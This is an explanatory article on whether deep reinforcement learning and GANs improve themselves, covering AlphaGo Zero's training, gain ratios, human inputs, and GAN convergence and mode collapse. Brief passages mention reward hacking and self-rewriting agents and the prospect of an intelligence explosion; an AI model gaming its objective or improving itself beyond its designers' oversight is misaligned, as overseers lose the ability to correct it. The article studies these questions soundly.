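# Can deep reinforcement learning and generative adversarial networks improve themselves without people, and is there a point at which improvement sustains itself?

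## What it means for a learning system to improve itself

Deep reinforcement learning and generative adversarial networks (GANs) are two methods of training neural networks, the kind of program behind most current artificial intelligence. In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts to make high scores more likely. In a GAN, two networks train against each other. One produces imitations of real data, and the other separates the imitations from the real data. Both methods run in a loop. Once someone starts it, the loop can repeat millions of times without anyone correcting the individual steps, and the final network usually performs far better than the initial one.

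People disagree about whether this counts as self-improvement, and more sharply about whether such loops will at some point sustain their own progress without human help. This is partly because they tend to conflate three questions: whether the loop runs without people, whether it keeps improving, and whether the system still pursues what people wanted from it. A loop can run unattended for a year but stop improving after the first week. It can also keep getting better at its stated objective in a way its designers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking.

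*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path from human-level to superhuman AI, uses the "self" in "self-improvement" to mean only that the process of improvement feeds back into itself.

### How training works

A neural network computes output numbers from input numbers. For example, it can take the brightness of each pixel in an image, multiply and add those values through many layers, and output the probability that the image shows a cat. The multipliers are called weights, and a large network has billions of them. The weights store what the network has learned, so two networks with the same design but different weights can behave completely differently. Before training, the weights are mostly random and the output is useless.

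Training also needs an objective, a number that measures how well the network is doing. It may be a loss (roughly, how wrong the network is about cats), which training lowers, or a reward, which training raises. Training improves the network only by this measure, and nothing in the process prevents the network from getting worse at whatever the objective leaves out.

Gradient descent is the usual way of adjusting the weights. For each weight, the algorithm works out whether a slightly larger value would raise or lower the objective. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that improves the objective, and repeats this on fresh data. *Towards a Hands-Free Query Optimizer through Deep Learning* (2018), a paper on database software, describes the version for rewards, which slightly increases a weight if a larger value would bring more reward and slightly decreases it if a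 larger value would bring less. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm usually cannot calculate these effects exactly and has to estimate them from trial runs. The whole procedure is mechanical, and much the same arithmetic is used for recognising images, playing chess and optimising database queries.

Reinforcement learning applies this to behaviour. In the standard account, set out in *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent observes the state of its environment (a game board, a simulator, a physical room) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, which in deep reinforcement learning is a neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward the agent can expect over time. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and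 colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of a robot arm learning to grasp, with a reward of 1 for a stable grasp and 0 otherwise. On a real robot, a person, a hand-written check or a learned success detector has to judge every attempt before the reward can be assigned. Whatever decides whether an output is right, in robotics or elsewhere, is a verifier. In a board game, the rules serve as the verifier, and applying them takes almost no effort.

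A GAN has a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns random numbers into a sample, such as an image of a handwritten digit. The discriminator takes in either a generated image or one from a collection of real images, and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between the two networks, adjusting one to raise a shared objective and the other to lower it. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which introduced the method, compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. GANs come up in discussions of self-improvement because each network supplies the other's training signal. As the discriminator gets better, the generator's task gets harder without anyone having to prepare the harder task.

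### Three levels of improvement

All of this is parameter-level improvement, in which a system's weights get better under a fixed objective and learning rule. For example, if the grasping robot loses points whenever an object slips, reinforcement learning that tunes its grip under that penalty improves the robot at the parameter level. Luo and colleagues describe standard reinforcement learning in general this way, since its designers choose the objective and the update rule before training begins.

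In procedure-level improvement, a system changes its own training tasks, learning rule or program. For the same robot, this could mean a search that revises the slip penalty itself and keeps the revision if robots trained under it grasp better. Luo and colleagues are firm that more improvement under a fixed procedure does not become procedure-level improvement. A million further rounds of training under a fixed penalty leave the penalty unchanged. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) proposes testing whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code, tests the results and keeps an archive of versions, passes this test because an edited agent takes part in the next round of editing.

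In most of the searches for rewards and learning rules that Luo and colleagues review, however, the outer search that does the revising stays as its designers wrote it. Whether a system improves itself also depends on what counts as the system. If a separate language model rewrites the robot's penalty, the robot has not changed its own procedure, but the robot and the language model together have. Some disputes about whether a system improved "itself" are probably about where to draw this boundary. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, deals with this by fixing a system boundary and using it for every comparison.

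Successor-level improvement means that a system does the research that produces the next, more capable system. For example, a language model might design and run the training of its replacement. Sunehag notes that current models already do part of this work by helping people write code and prepare training tasks for later models, while people direct and review it. For recursive self-improvement, he also requires each system to help produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. Without that condition, systems could keep getting better while each took as much work to produce as the last, or more.

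Evidence that a system can improve itself at one level does not show that it can at another. A GAN whose generated faces get sharper has improved its weights, but this doesn't show that it could revise its own training, let alone design a better GAN.

### What people supply

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement as a system taking part in producing a better version of itself or of its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". People may supply that evaluator, as well as the network, the data and the electricity. There are six human inputs to check when someone claims that a system improves "without human intervention".

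1. The objective. Who decided which quantity the training would push up or down?
2. The data or environment. Who collected the examples, or built the game or simulator in which the agent acts? With physical robots someone may also have to put the objects back after each attempt.
3. The network design and the learning rule. Did the system find either of these, or did it start with both?
4. The settings, such as the size of each weight change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (2021) describes the usual practice, which is to train the agent repeatedly under different settings. The one impressive run in a paper may be the survivor of many.
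5. Computing power. Did later cycles get more of it than earlier ones? *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports an experiment with agents that rewrite themselves, and its designers gave every version the same evaluation budget so that a gain would reflect a better algorithm and not extra computing.
6. The decision when to stop and which version to keep.

In the first GANs, the discriminator graded the generated images, so the training loop ran without people. But Goodfellow and colleagues supplied all six inputs to that loop. They wrote the objective, designed both networks, and took their real images from three existing collections, one each of handwritten digits, faces and small photographs. They chose gradient training with momentum, a standard refinement that smooths the steps, and set one discriminator step for each generator step because that schedule needed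 the least computation. They also had to find the computers and decide when to end the training.

Claims of autonomy often rest on the sixth item alone. Chen and colleagues distinguish loops in which a person reviews each change, loops in which an automatic signal evaluates changes and people audit the outcome, and closed loops with no human review. Nearly all the work in their survey falls in the second group. They also note that their scheme takes the objective as given, so even a loop that counts as fully closed may use an objective that a person wrote.

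Requiring a system to do without all six inputs would be too strict. We say that chess players improve even though none of them invented the rules of chess. The checklist is more useful for comparing claims by which inputs people supplied and whether the system has taken over any of them.

### The gain ratio

Whether repeated improvement levels off depends on the gain ratio, which is the gain from one cycle of improvement divided by the gain from the cycle before. Suppose the first cycle adds 10 points on some test and the ratio stays at 0.5. The following cycles add 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total gain never passes 20 points however many cycles run. At a ratio of 1, every cycle adds another 10 points. At 1.1, the gains grow to 11, then 12.1, then 13.3.

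| Gain ratio | Gain in cycle 2 | Gain in cycle 10 | Total after 10 cycles | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.02 | 19.98 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3.9 | 65 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 1.1 | 11 | 23.6 | 159 | none |

If the ratio of each gain to the one before is constant and below 1, the total gain can't exceed the first gain divided by one minus the ratio. With a first gain of 10 points, a ratio of 0.95 limits the total to 200 points, while a ratio of 1.05 lets it grow without limit. But the second gain is 9.5 points in one case and 10.5 in the other, a difference that a noisy test could easily hide, so early results are a poor guide to whether the ratio is above or below 1.

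In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) put a similar number at the centre of the debate, using an analogy from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, each neutron causes fissions that release on average k further neutrons. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. The first man-made pile to exceed 1, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes until the experimenters shut it down. Yudkowsky asked what the corresponding value would be for an AI that uses its abilities to improve itself. He sketched a "fizzle" for values below 1, a "combustion" at roughly the pace of economic growth for values just above 1, and an "explosion" for values far above 1.

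The Chicago pile also shows that the gain ratio alone doesn't determine how fast a system grows. Its k exceeded 1 only because a small share of neutrons emerged late. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The gain ratio measures growth per cycle, and a cycle may take a second or a year.

The ratio of each gain to the one before can also change from cycle to cycle. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that gains which shrink in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on still add up without limit. The ratio is always below 1, but it gets closer to 1 with each cycle. In practice, this growth may be too slow to matter. If the first gain is 10 points, the total passes 50 in the 83rd cycle and needs more than 12,000 cycles to pass 100.

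Ord also raises the difficulty of choosing a scale. Chess ratings use the Elo system, a logarithmic scale on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds of winning. A program that gains 400 points in every cycle has a gain ratio of 1 in Elo, but a gain ratio of 10 if we measure its odds against a fixed opponent. Both scales are valid, and the right scale for general ability is not obvious.

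Improvement is self-sustaining if it keeps its pace or accelerates without growing human effort. Effort matters because, as Sunehag observes, progress can speed up in calendar time even as each comparable step takes more work, if enough workers and machines are added. A laboratory that holds its gain ratio at 1 by doubling its staff every cycle has not reached a self-sustaining point, but it might have if its staff stayed the same while its machines did more and more of the work.

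There are four main views of where these loops lead, and more than one could be right because they partly concern different levels of improvement. Some researchers hold that the loops already improve themselves, and cite AlphaGo Zero, which reached superhuman strength at the board game Go through self-play, or training on games against itself. Others hold that gains level off at what people supplied. The theory of Goodfellow and colleagues implies this for a GAN, since in the ideal end state the generator's samples follow the same probability distribution as the real data and neither network can improve. Those who expect a self-sustaining point mostly follow the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Their opponents expect diminishing returns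 and bottlenecks to prevent this. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's case cites evidence that exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in chess, Go and weather prediction.

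## The case that reinforcement learning already improves itself

The first of these views is based on the source of training data. When a network learns from human examples, the supply is limited, and more training does not improve the examples. A reinforcement learning agent produces its data by acting, so when the agent improves, its data can improve too. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that a strong agent will quickly outgrow any fixed method of generating data, and that only data from its own experience can keep improving as the agent does.

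Go provides the clearest example. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that Go programs had been stuck at about strong amateur level for years, and that experts expected to wait at least another decade for one at grandmaster level. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. AlphaGo had started by imitating the moves of human experts, but AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, learned without using those moves.

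### How AlphaGo Zero trained

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a program with a single neural network. The network takes in the current board and the seven positions before it. It outputs a probability for each of 362 possible moves (the 361 points on the board, plus passing) and a number from −1 (loss) to 1 (win) that predicts the result for the player to move. The weights started out random, so both outputs were useless at first. Training then repeated four steps.

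1. Search. Before each move, a tree search runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. Each simulation follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network evaluates that position, and the search averages the result into the score of every move on the way there. To pick a move within a simulation, the search adds the move's average score so far to a bonus. The bonus is large for moves that have a high probability from the network but few simulations so far.
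2. Play. The program plays both sides of a game. For the first 30 moves it picks each move in proportion to the number of simulations that went through it, which keeps the games varied. After that it plays the move with the most simulations. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
3. Train. For every position in the game, the program stores the share of simulations that each move received and the eventual winner. Gradient descent then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to those shares and its prediction gets closer to the actual result.
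4. Replace. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the job of generating games. A network that was only equally strong would pass this test by luck about one time in fifty.

The loss is

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the network's prediction v and the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. If the network predicted 0.4, the term is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96 when the player lost and (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 when the player won.

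The second term compares the network's move probabilities, p, with the search's, π. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the search sends 20%, 75% and 5% of its simulations through them. We multiply the logarithm of each network probability by the search's share for that move, add the results and reverse the sign, which gives 1.12. If the network's probabilities matched the search's, the term would fall to 0.69, the lowest value possible for that search result.

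In the third term, θ is all the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant, 0.0001. This penalty on large weights makes the network less likely to fit the quirks of particular games. No part of the formula depends on how people play.

The search can improve on the network, even though it relies on the same network for its evaluations, because it combines many evaluations of positions further into the game. The network computes its own move probabilities from the current position alone. Suppose a move looks strong but loses a group of stones four moves later. The network may give it a high probability at first. Once the simulations reach the positions after the capture, the evaluations there will probably be low, so the move's average will fall and later simulations will try other moves. Where a simulation reaches the end of a game, the search also replaces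 the network's estimate with the exact result under the rules.

This effect is large. In the final version, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without any search, and 5,185 with search. By the Elo formula, that gap implies odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search, though such long odds can't be checked by playing. The network's rating without search was also close to the 3,144 of the 2015 AlphaGo, which had used search and 176 graphics processors to beat the European champion. Training had built into the network much of what previously took a search to find, and the next search could start from there. By the same logic, training on the search's results stops improving the network once the search no longer finds better moves than the network proposes.

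### Results against earlier programs and human data

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, it overtook the version that beat Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, Silver and colleagues played the two against each other under the conditions of the 2016 match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0, using four of Google's AI chips to its opponent's 48. A second run, with a network about twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting version won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

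To compare self-play with learning from people, Silver and colleagues trained a second network, of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict moves in human games. On professional games it picked the human move 54% of the time, against 49% for the self-play network of the same size. It also played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours and ended up much stronger. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that the professionals had not known.

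This is good evidence that imitating people can limit a system. The result against Master is weaker evidence because Master differed in more than one way. It used much the same learning method, but it started from human games and kept some hand-made features from earlier versions. A program that beats every available opponent may also still play badly in some positions, and researchers later found ways to beat superhuman Go programs.

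### What people still supplied

Silver and colleagues state that training ran without human intervention, which is true of each run once it had started. The checklist of human inputs describes people's involvement more fully.

| Input | What people supplied | What the loop did itself |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The reward for winning and the loss formula | Nothing |
| Data or environment | The rules, the legal moves, the scoring system and the board's symmetries | Produced every training game |
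| Network design and learning rule | A design from image recognition, the tree search and gradient descent | Nothing |
| Settings | The learning schedule, the number of simulations and the amount of random exploration | Adjusted the threshold for resigning lost games |
| Computing power | All of it | Nothing |
| When to stop and which version to keep | The length of each run and the 55% rule | Applied the rule to each new version |

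The loop fully automated only the production of games, the input that had needed thousands of human players. Some of the other inputs also mattered a great deal. Silver and colleagues tested their network design against the older AlphaGo's on the same set of self-play games. People had made two changes to the design: using a different type of layer, which added more than 600 Elo points, and merging two separate networks into one, which added about 600 more. The researchers also used an automatic optimiser to tune the search settings on a network from a preliminary run, and tuned them again before the 40-day run.

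Training took far more computing power than running the finished program, which needed only one machine. During training, each move took about 0.4 seconds of search. If a game lasts around 200 moves and a machine searches one move at a time, 4.9 million games would take a single machine about 12 years. To finish in three days, DeepMind would have needed around 1,500 machines.

Whether this counts as self-improvement depends partly on the definition. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls early learning programs, such as Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts player, "advanced learning systems" rather than self-improving ones because their learning algorithms stayed fixed. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero would not be self-improving either, since its loss formula and search procedure did not change over 29 million games. But the survey's formal definition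 for modern agents is looser and includes updates to a model's weights that the system itself brings about.

The looser definition seems more useful here. A stronger AlphaGo Zero generated better games, and those games trained a still stronger one, so the program did improve itself at the parameter level. This gives no evidence about the procedure level, because the program could not change how it learned.

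### Fewer human inputs in later systems

DeepMind's next systems gradually removed some of the remaining human inputs. AlphaZero, published in full in 2018, applied one algorithm to Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). It no longer used the Go board's symmetries or the 55% test. It also used nearly the same settings for all three games, whereas AlphaGo Zero's designers had tuned its settings for Go. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, and the rest were draws. People still supplied each game's rules and a way to represent its board and moves.

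AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out what position follows each simulated move. MuZero, from 2020, instead searches using a model it learns. The model predicts what matters for planning, namely the reward, the likely winner and the best next moves. MuZero matched AlphaZero's play in all three board games, and the same method set new records on a standard collection of Atari video games, where the program isn't given the rules. But MuZero still needed the real game to show which moves were legal in the actual position and to produce the results it learned from.

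Both systems still trained on games that people had picked. XLand, from 2021, is a simulated three-dimensional world in which software generates the tasks. The software varies the terrain, the objects, the other players and the goals, such as holding a certain object or keeping it out of an opponent's sight. An automatic filter selects tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the agent, so the training gets harder as the agent improves. After training, the agents could play versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that they had not trained on.

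AdA, an agent that DeepMind described in 2023, trained in a larger version of this world. Given an unfamiliar task, it tries things out, remembers the results, and often solves the task within a few attempts, about as fast as a person. Its weights don't change while it does this, because training has already produced a network that can adapt through memory alone.

XLand and AdA automated the choice of individual tasks, but this required people to build a much larger environment. Designers at DeepMind wrote the physics, the kinds of objects, the possible goals and the filter's criteria. An agent could meet a combination of these that no person had seen, but only within the kinds of problems the generator could produce. People went from picking tasks to designing the space they come from, which takes less work per task and may be the more important decision.

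### Whether reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) extend this view from games to intelligence in general. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They argue that a rich environment forces an agent to acquire many abilities in pursuit of one goal. A squirrel whose only goal is to minimise hunger must still recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location. On this view, designers don't have to specify each ability separately.

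They also argue that the exact reward may matter little. Suppose an agent gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To do this very well in the real world, it might need to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, and eventually found a company. If this is right, many different objectives would lead to similar abilities, so the objective is a much smaller human input than it appears.

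AlphaZero is their main example. Earlier Go researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, each with its own objective. AlphaZero was rewarded only for winning, and it learned all of these together, along with skills that researchers had never defined precisely. This supports the claim that one simple reward can produce many abilities, but only those its environment requires, so a program that plays only Go does not learn to read a map. The larger claim needs an environment about as rich as the natural world, and an agent that can learn there in a reasonable time. *Reward is enough* does not guarantee that such an agent is possible. Silver and colleagues call it a conjecture, and accept that one could construct environments in which learning fails.

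Researchers also dispute whether a single number can represent everything that matters. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that it can't, and that agents should track several objectives separately. *Reward is enough* had already argued that one reward can combine several objectives with different weights. But someone has to choose the weights, and an agent trained on a badly weighted reward might be very capable without being what people wanted.

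### The objection that games are special

A critic can accept the results in Go and still doubt that they carry over to other problems. The rules of Go determine the winner of every game exactly, with almost no computation, and a computer can play as many games as its owner can afford. Few problems outside games are like this. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement, Silver and Hassabis (2017) limited their hopes to "other structured problems", such as protein folding and the search for new materials. Silver and Sutton concede that the agents of that period never moved from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended reality.

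Some important fields do have exact verifiers. In formal mathematics, people write proofs in a language that a computer can check line by line. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated around 100 million more by reinforcement learning with a proof checker. In 2024, together with a separate geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates many variants and trains on them before returning to the original, as DeepMind explained in *Nature* in November 2025.

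AlphaProof is strong evidence that the method works outside board games. A checker can confirm a proof that no person has thought of, just as the rules of Go can confirm a win with an unfamiliar opening. But people still wrote the initial proofs, built the checker, and translated the Olympiad problems into the formal language by hand. A proof checker also can't determine which theorems are worth proving.

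For fields without an exact verifier, Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards, which are signals that come from the consequences of an action. They contrast these with the usual practice of having a person judge the output in advance. For example, an expert might rate a cake recipe by reading it, whereas a grounded reward would come from someone who baked the cake, ate it and reported how it tasted. If the expert underrates an unusual recipe, an agent that learns from the expert will avoid it, however good the cake would have been. Similarly, a Go teacher who marked moves by professional convention might have marked down AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences.

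The real world has many such signals, including exam results, heart rates, energy use and the strength of a material. Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could state a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network could combine suitable measurements into a reward. If the combination turned out to be wrong, the user's feedback would correct it. People would keep control of the objective, and a small amount of human input would direct a large amount of learning.

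This is the best reply available, but it is much less well supported than the one from mathematics. The health and language assistants in the essay are proposals, not experiments. Measurements are also less reliable than the rules of Go. A tutor can raise a student's exam marks by teaching exam technique and very little Spanish. User feedback might catch this, but it would bring back some of the human judgement that grounded rewards were supposed to replace, and Silver and Sutton accept that perfect alignment with what the user wants is not guaranteed.

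The approach has had some success outside simulations, in robotics. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported on robots that learned from their own attempts at tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. On some of the hardest tasks, its method more than doubled how much work the robots completed in a given time and roughly halved their failures. But the robots also learned from human demonstrations, and experts took over by remote control to correct mistakes during the practice runs. Ren and colleagues now list software engineering, web navigation and scientific discovery alongside robotics as areas where researchers apply self-improving agents.

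Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from one continuous stream of experience over months or years. AlphaGo Zero's runs lasted weeks at most. Networks that train for a long time on changing data can gradually lose their ability to learn.

Real-world trials are also slow, and a better verifier would not change that. AlphaGo Zero finished 4.9 million games in its three-day run, about 19 per second. A robot arm that attempted one grasp every ten seconds would need about a year and a half to make as many attempts, and a drug trial can take years to produce a single result. Silver and Sutton regard this slowness as a possible safety benefit, a "natural brake" on the pace of self-improvement. More robots would shorten the wait but cost more money. A simulator could shorten it much further, but someone would first have to build one accurate enough for the skills learned in it to work in the real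 world.

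## How generative adversarial networks improve and where they stop

GAN training doesn't have to wait for robots or drug trials, because the discriminator can score an image as soon as the generator produces it. The discriminator also gets stronger during training, like the opponent in AlphaGo Zero's self-play. AlphaGo Zero was trained to win, and nobody knows how far its play still was from perfect, but a GAN is trained to match a collection of real data, so training can't improve it further once its output matches that data.

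### The objective and its optimum

Goodfellow and colleagues put the contest between the two networks into one formula:

min_G max_D V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real sample, G(z) is the sample the generator makes from random numbers z, D is the discriminator's probability that a sample is real, and E is an average over many samples. The first term rises as the discriminator gives real samples higher probabilities, and the second rises as it gives generated samples lower ones. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it.

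To find the best possible discriminator for a given generator, we can look at one possible sample at a time. If x appears with probability p_data(x) in the real data and p_g(x) in the generator's output, it contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. This is highest when

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

If the discriminator sees equal numbers of real and generated samples, this is just the share of the x's that are real.

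Suppose the real data has only two pictures, a cat that makes up 80% and a dog that makes up 20%. An untrained generator produces each half the time. The best discriminator gives the cat a probability of being real of 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62, and the dog 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. With natural logarithms, V is then about −1.285. The generator can lower V by producing more cats, since the discriminator gives those the higher probability. The table shows what happens if the generator shifts toward cats ten percentage points at a time and the discriminator adapts fully after each shift.

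| Generator's share of cats | Discriminator on the cat | Discriminator on the dog | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | −1.285 |
| 60% | 0.57 | 0.33 | −1.338 |
| 70% | 0.53 | 0.40 | −1.373 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.386 |

The three shifts lower V by 0.053, 0.035 and 0.013, so the ratio of each gain to the one before it is 0.66 and then 0.38. The gains then stop because the discriminator outputs 1/2 for both pictures, which is no better than guessing and gives the generator no signal favoring either one.

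Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this holds in general. Against the best discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the generator's distribution differs from that of the real data. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The minimum of V is therefore −log 4, or about −1.386, and only a generator that reproduces the distribution of the real data reaches it.

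Even with this ceiling, a GAN can produce a convincing photograph of a person who doesn't exist, which few human artists could do by hand, and the face need not resemble any particular face in the collection. But the formula doesn't rank one real photograph above another. If 30% of the photographs in the collection are blurry, 30% of an ideal generator's photographs will be blurry too. Similarly, training a GAN on amateur Go games would push it toward amateur play, including the mistakes.

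### Why training can circle the optimum

The proof that training reaches this optimum assumes that the networks can represent any function they need, that the discriminator reaches its best response at every step, and that each update changes the generator's probabilities directly. Real training adjusts weights, which affect many probabilities at once, and the discriminator usually gets only a step or two of training before the generator is updated again. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey, notes that the standard guarantees of global convergence fail when both players are neural networks. It describes the usual remedies as practical methods, not exact solvers.

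Even the first GANs needed a change to the generator's training objective, which was to lower log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sample is real. Early in training, the generator's samples are so poor that D might be 1%. log(1 − D) then hardly changes when D rises a little, so the generator receives a very weak signal. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended training the generator to raise log D instead, which keeps the same optimum but makes the signal about 100 times as strong at D = 0.01.

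A stronger signal doesn't guarantee that training converges. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) shows this with a GAN small enough to work through by hand. The real data is always the number 0. The generator has a single weight, θ, and always outputs θ. The discriminator has a single weight, ψ, and gives a number x the score ψx, where a higher score means x is more likely to be fake. With a linear loss, the objective is ψθ, which the discriminator is trained to raise and the generator is trained to lower. The equilibrium is at θ = 0 and ψ = 0, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator gives every number a score of 0.

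If both networks take a gradient step of size h at the same time, the new values are

θ_new = θ − hψ

ψ_new = ψ + hθ

When we square these and add them, the cross terms cancel:

θ_new² + ψ_new² = (1 + h²)(θ² + ψ²)

Each step of size h therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + h²), which is always more than 1. With steps of 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of about 1.64 over 100 steps.

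Suppose training starts at θ = 1 and ψ = 0. While θ is positive, the discriminator's weight ψ grows and pushes θ down. After 16 steps θ has just passed the correct value of 0, but ψ is about 1.08, close to its peak, so the push on the generator is near its strongest when the generator should stop. The generator overshoots, the discriminator has to reverse, and θ then overshoots 0 again from the negative side.

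Smaller steps reduce the drift without removing it. A thousand steps of 0.01 add up to the same total and still increase the distance by about 5%. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the two weights move around a circle forever. When Mescheder and colleagues updated the networks alternately, as is done in most GANs, the weights also moved in stable cycles, with no sign of converging.

This happens because nothing pushes ψ towards zero. Even a generator that starts exactly on the real data will move off it if ψ isn't zero. Mescheder and colleagues therefore recommend a penalty on the discriminator's slope, which is ψ in this example. If we subtract ψ²/2 from the discriminator's objective and again take 100 steps of 0.1 from the same start, the distance shrinks to less than 1% of its initial value.

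For full-sized networks, the penalty discourages steep changes in the discriminator's output around real samples, generated samples or both. Mescheder and colleagues proved that training then converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. Their GANs for photographs of 1,000 kinds of object and for high-resolution faces failed quickly without a penalty, but trained stably when it was applied around real samples. The training loop could not have produced this fix itself, because the penalty changes the learning rule.

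### Mode collapse and the limits of BigGAN

The failure on photographs was mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of sample found in the data. The cat and dog example shows how this can happen. Suppose we freeze the discriminator at its first values, 0.62 for the cat and 0.29 for the dog, and keep training the generator. The generator then scores highest by producing only cats, because every cat gets a higher score than any dog.

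When the discriminator catches up, it gives the cat 0.8/1.8, or 0.44, and the dog 1, since every dog is now real. V is then about −1.237, further from the optimum than at the start. If we freeze the discriminator again, the generator's best response is to produce only dogs. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned against training the generator too long without updating the discriminator, and called the result "the Helvetica scenario".

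More computing power made generated images much better but did not solve these problems. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, whose networks had two to four times as many weights as earlier GANs and trained on eight times as many images per step. The standard measure of image quality, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares statistics of generated images with those of real ones and is lower when they are closer. BigGAN reduced the best FID on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object from 18.65 to 7.4.

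But training collapsed at this scale, and images that had been improving for days suddenly became useless. Brock and colleagues' baseline had run for a million steps. Training collapsed after 732,000 steps when they used larger batches of images, and after roughly 295,000 when they also used about twice as many weights. In both cases, the images before the collapse were better than the baseline's. Brock and colleagues therefore stopped training early and reported results from versions saved just before the collapse.

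At its default strength, the slope penalty prevented the collapse but lowered the Inception Score, another measure of image quality, by 45%. Even the weakest penalty that worked lowered the score by 20%. None of the tested combinations of methods for directly controlling the generator's weights stopped the collapse.

Another problem was that BigGAN's discriminator had memorised its training images. It classified more than 98% of them correctly, but its accuracy on real photographs it had not seen before was only 50–55%, about the same as guessing. Brock and colleagues considered this acceptable because the discriminator's job is to pass on what is in the training data. The memorisation still shows how closely the target is tied to the particular photographs that people collected.

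BigGAN is one of the systems that ran without people but did not keep improving. If its designers had let it train for longer, the final version would have been worse than the one they kept. BigGAN's results depended on choosing which version to keep, whereas that choice looks like a formality when AlphaGo Zero applies its 55% rule.

### What R3GAN fixed

Some of these problems turned out to be avoidable. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) traces mode collapse to the standard objective, which treats real and generated samples separately. The discriminator only has to find one boundary that separates real images from generated ones. The generator can then satisfy the objective by moving all its samples just across the nearest point on that boundary, without spreading them out among the real ones.

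Their system, R3GAN, uses an objective that Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau proposed in 2018, based on the difference between the discriminator's scores for a generated image and a real one. The scores of generated images are therefore measured relative to those of nearby real images. Earlier theory had shown that this removes the poor solutions in which the generator ignores part of the data. Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent may still fail to converge with this objective alone, so they added penalties on the discriminator's slope at both real and generated images.

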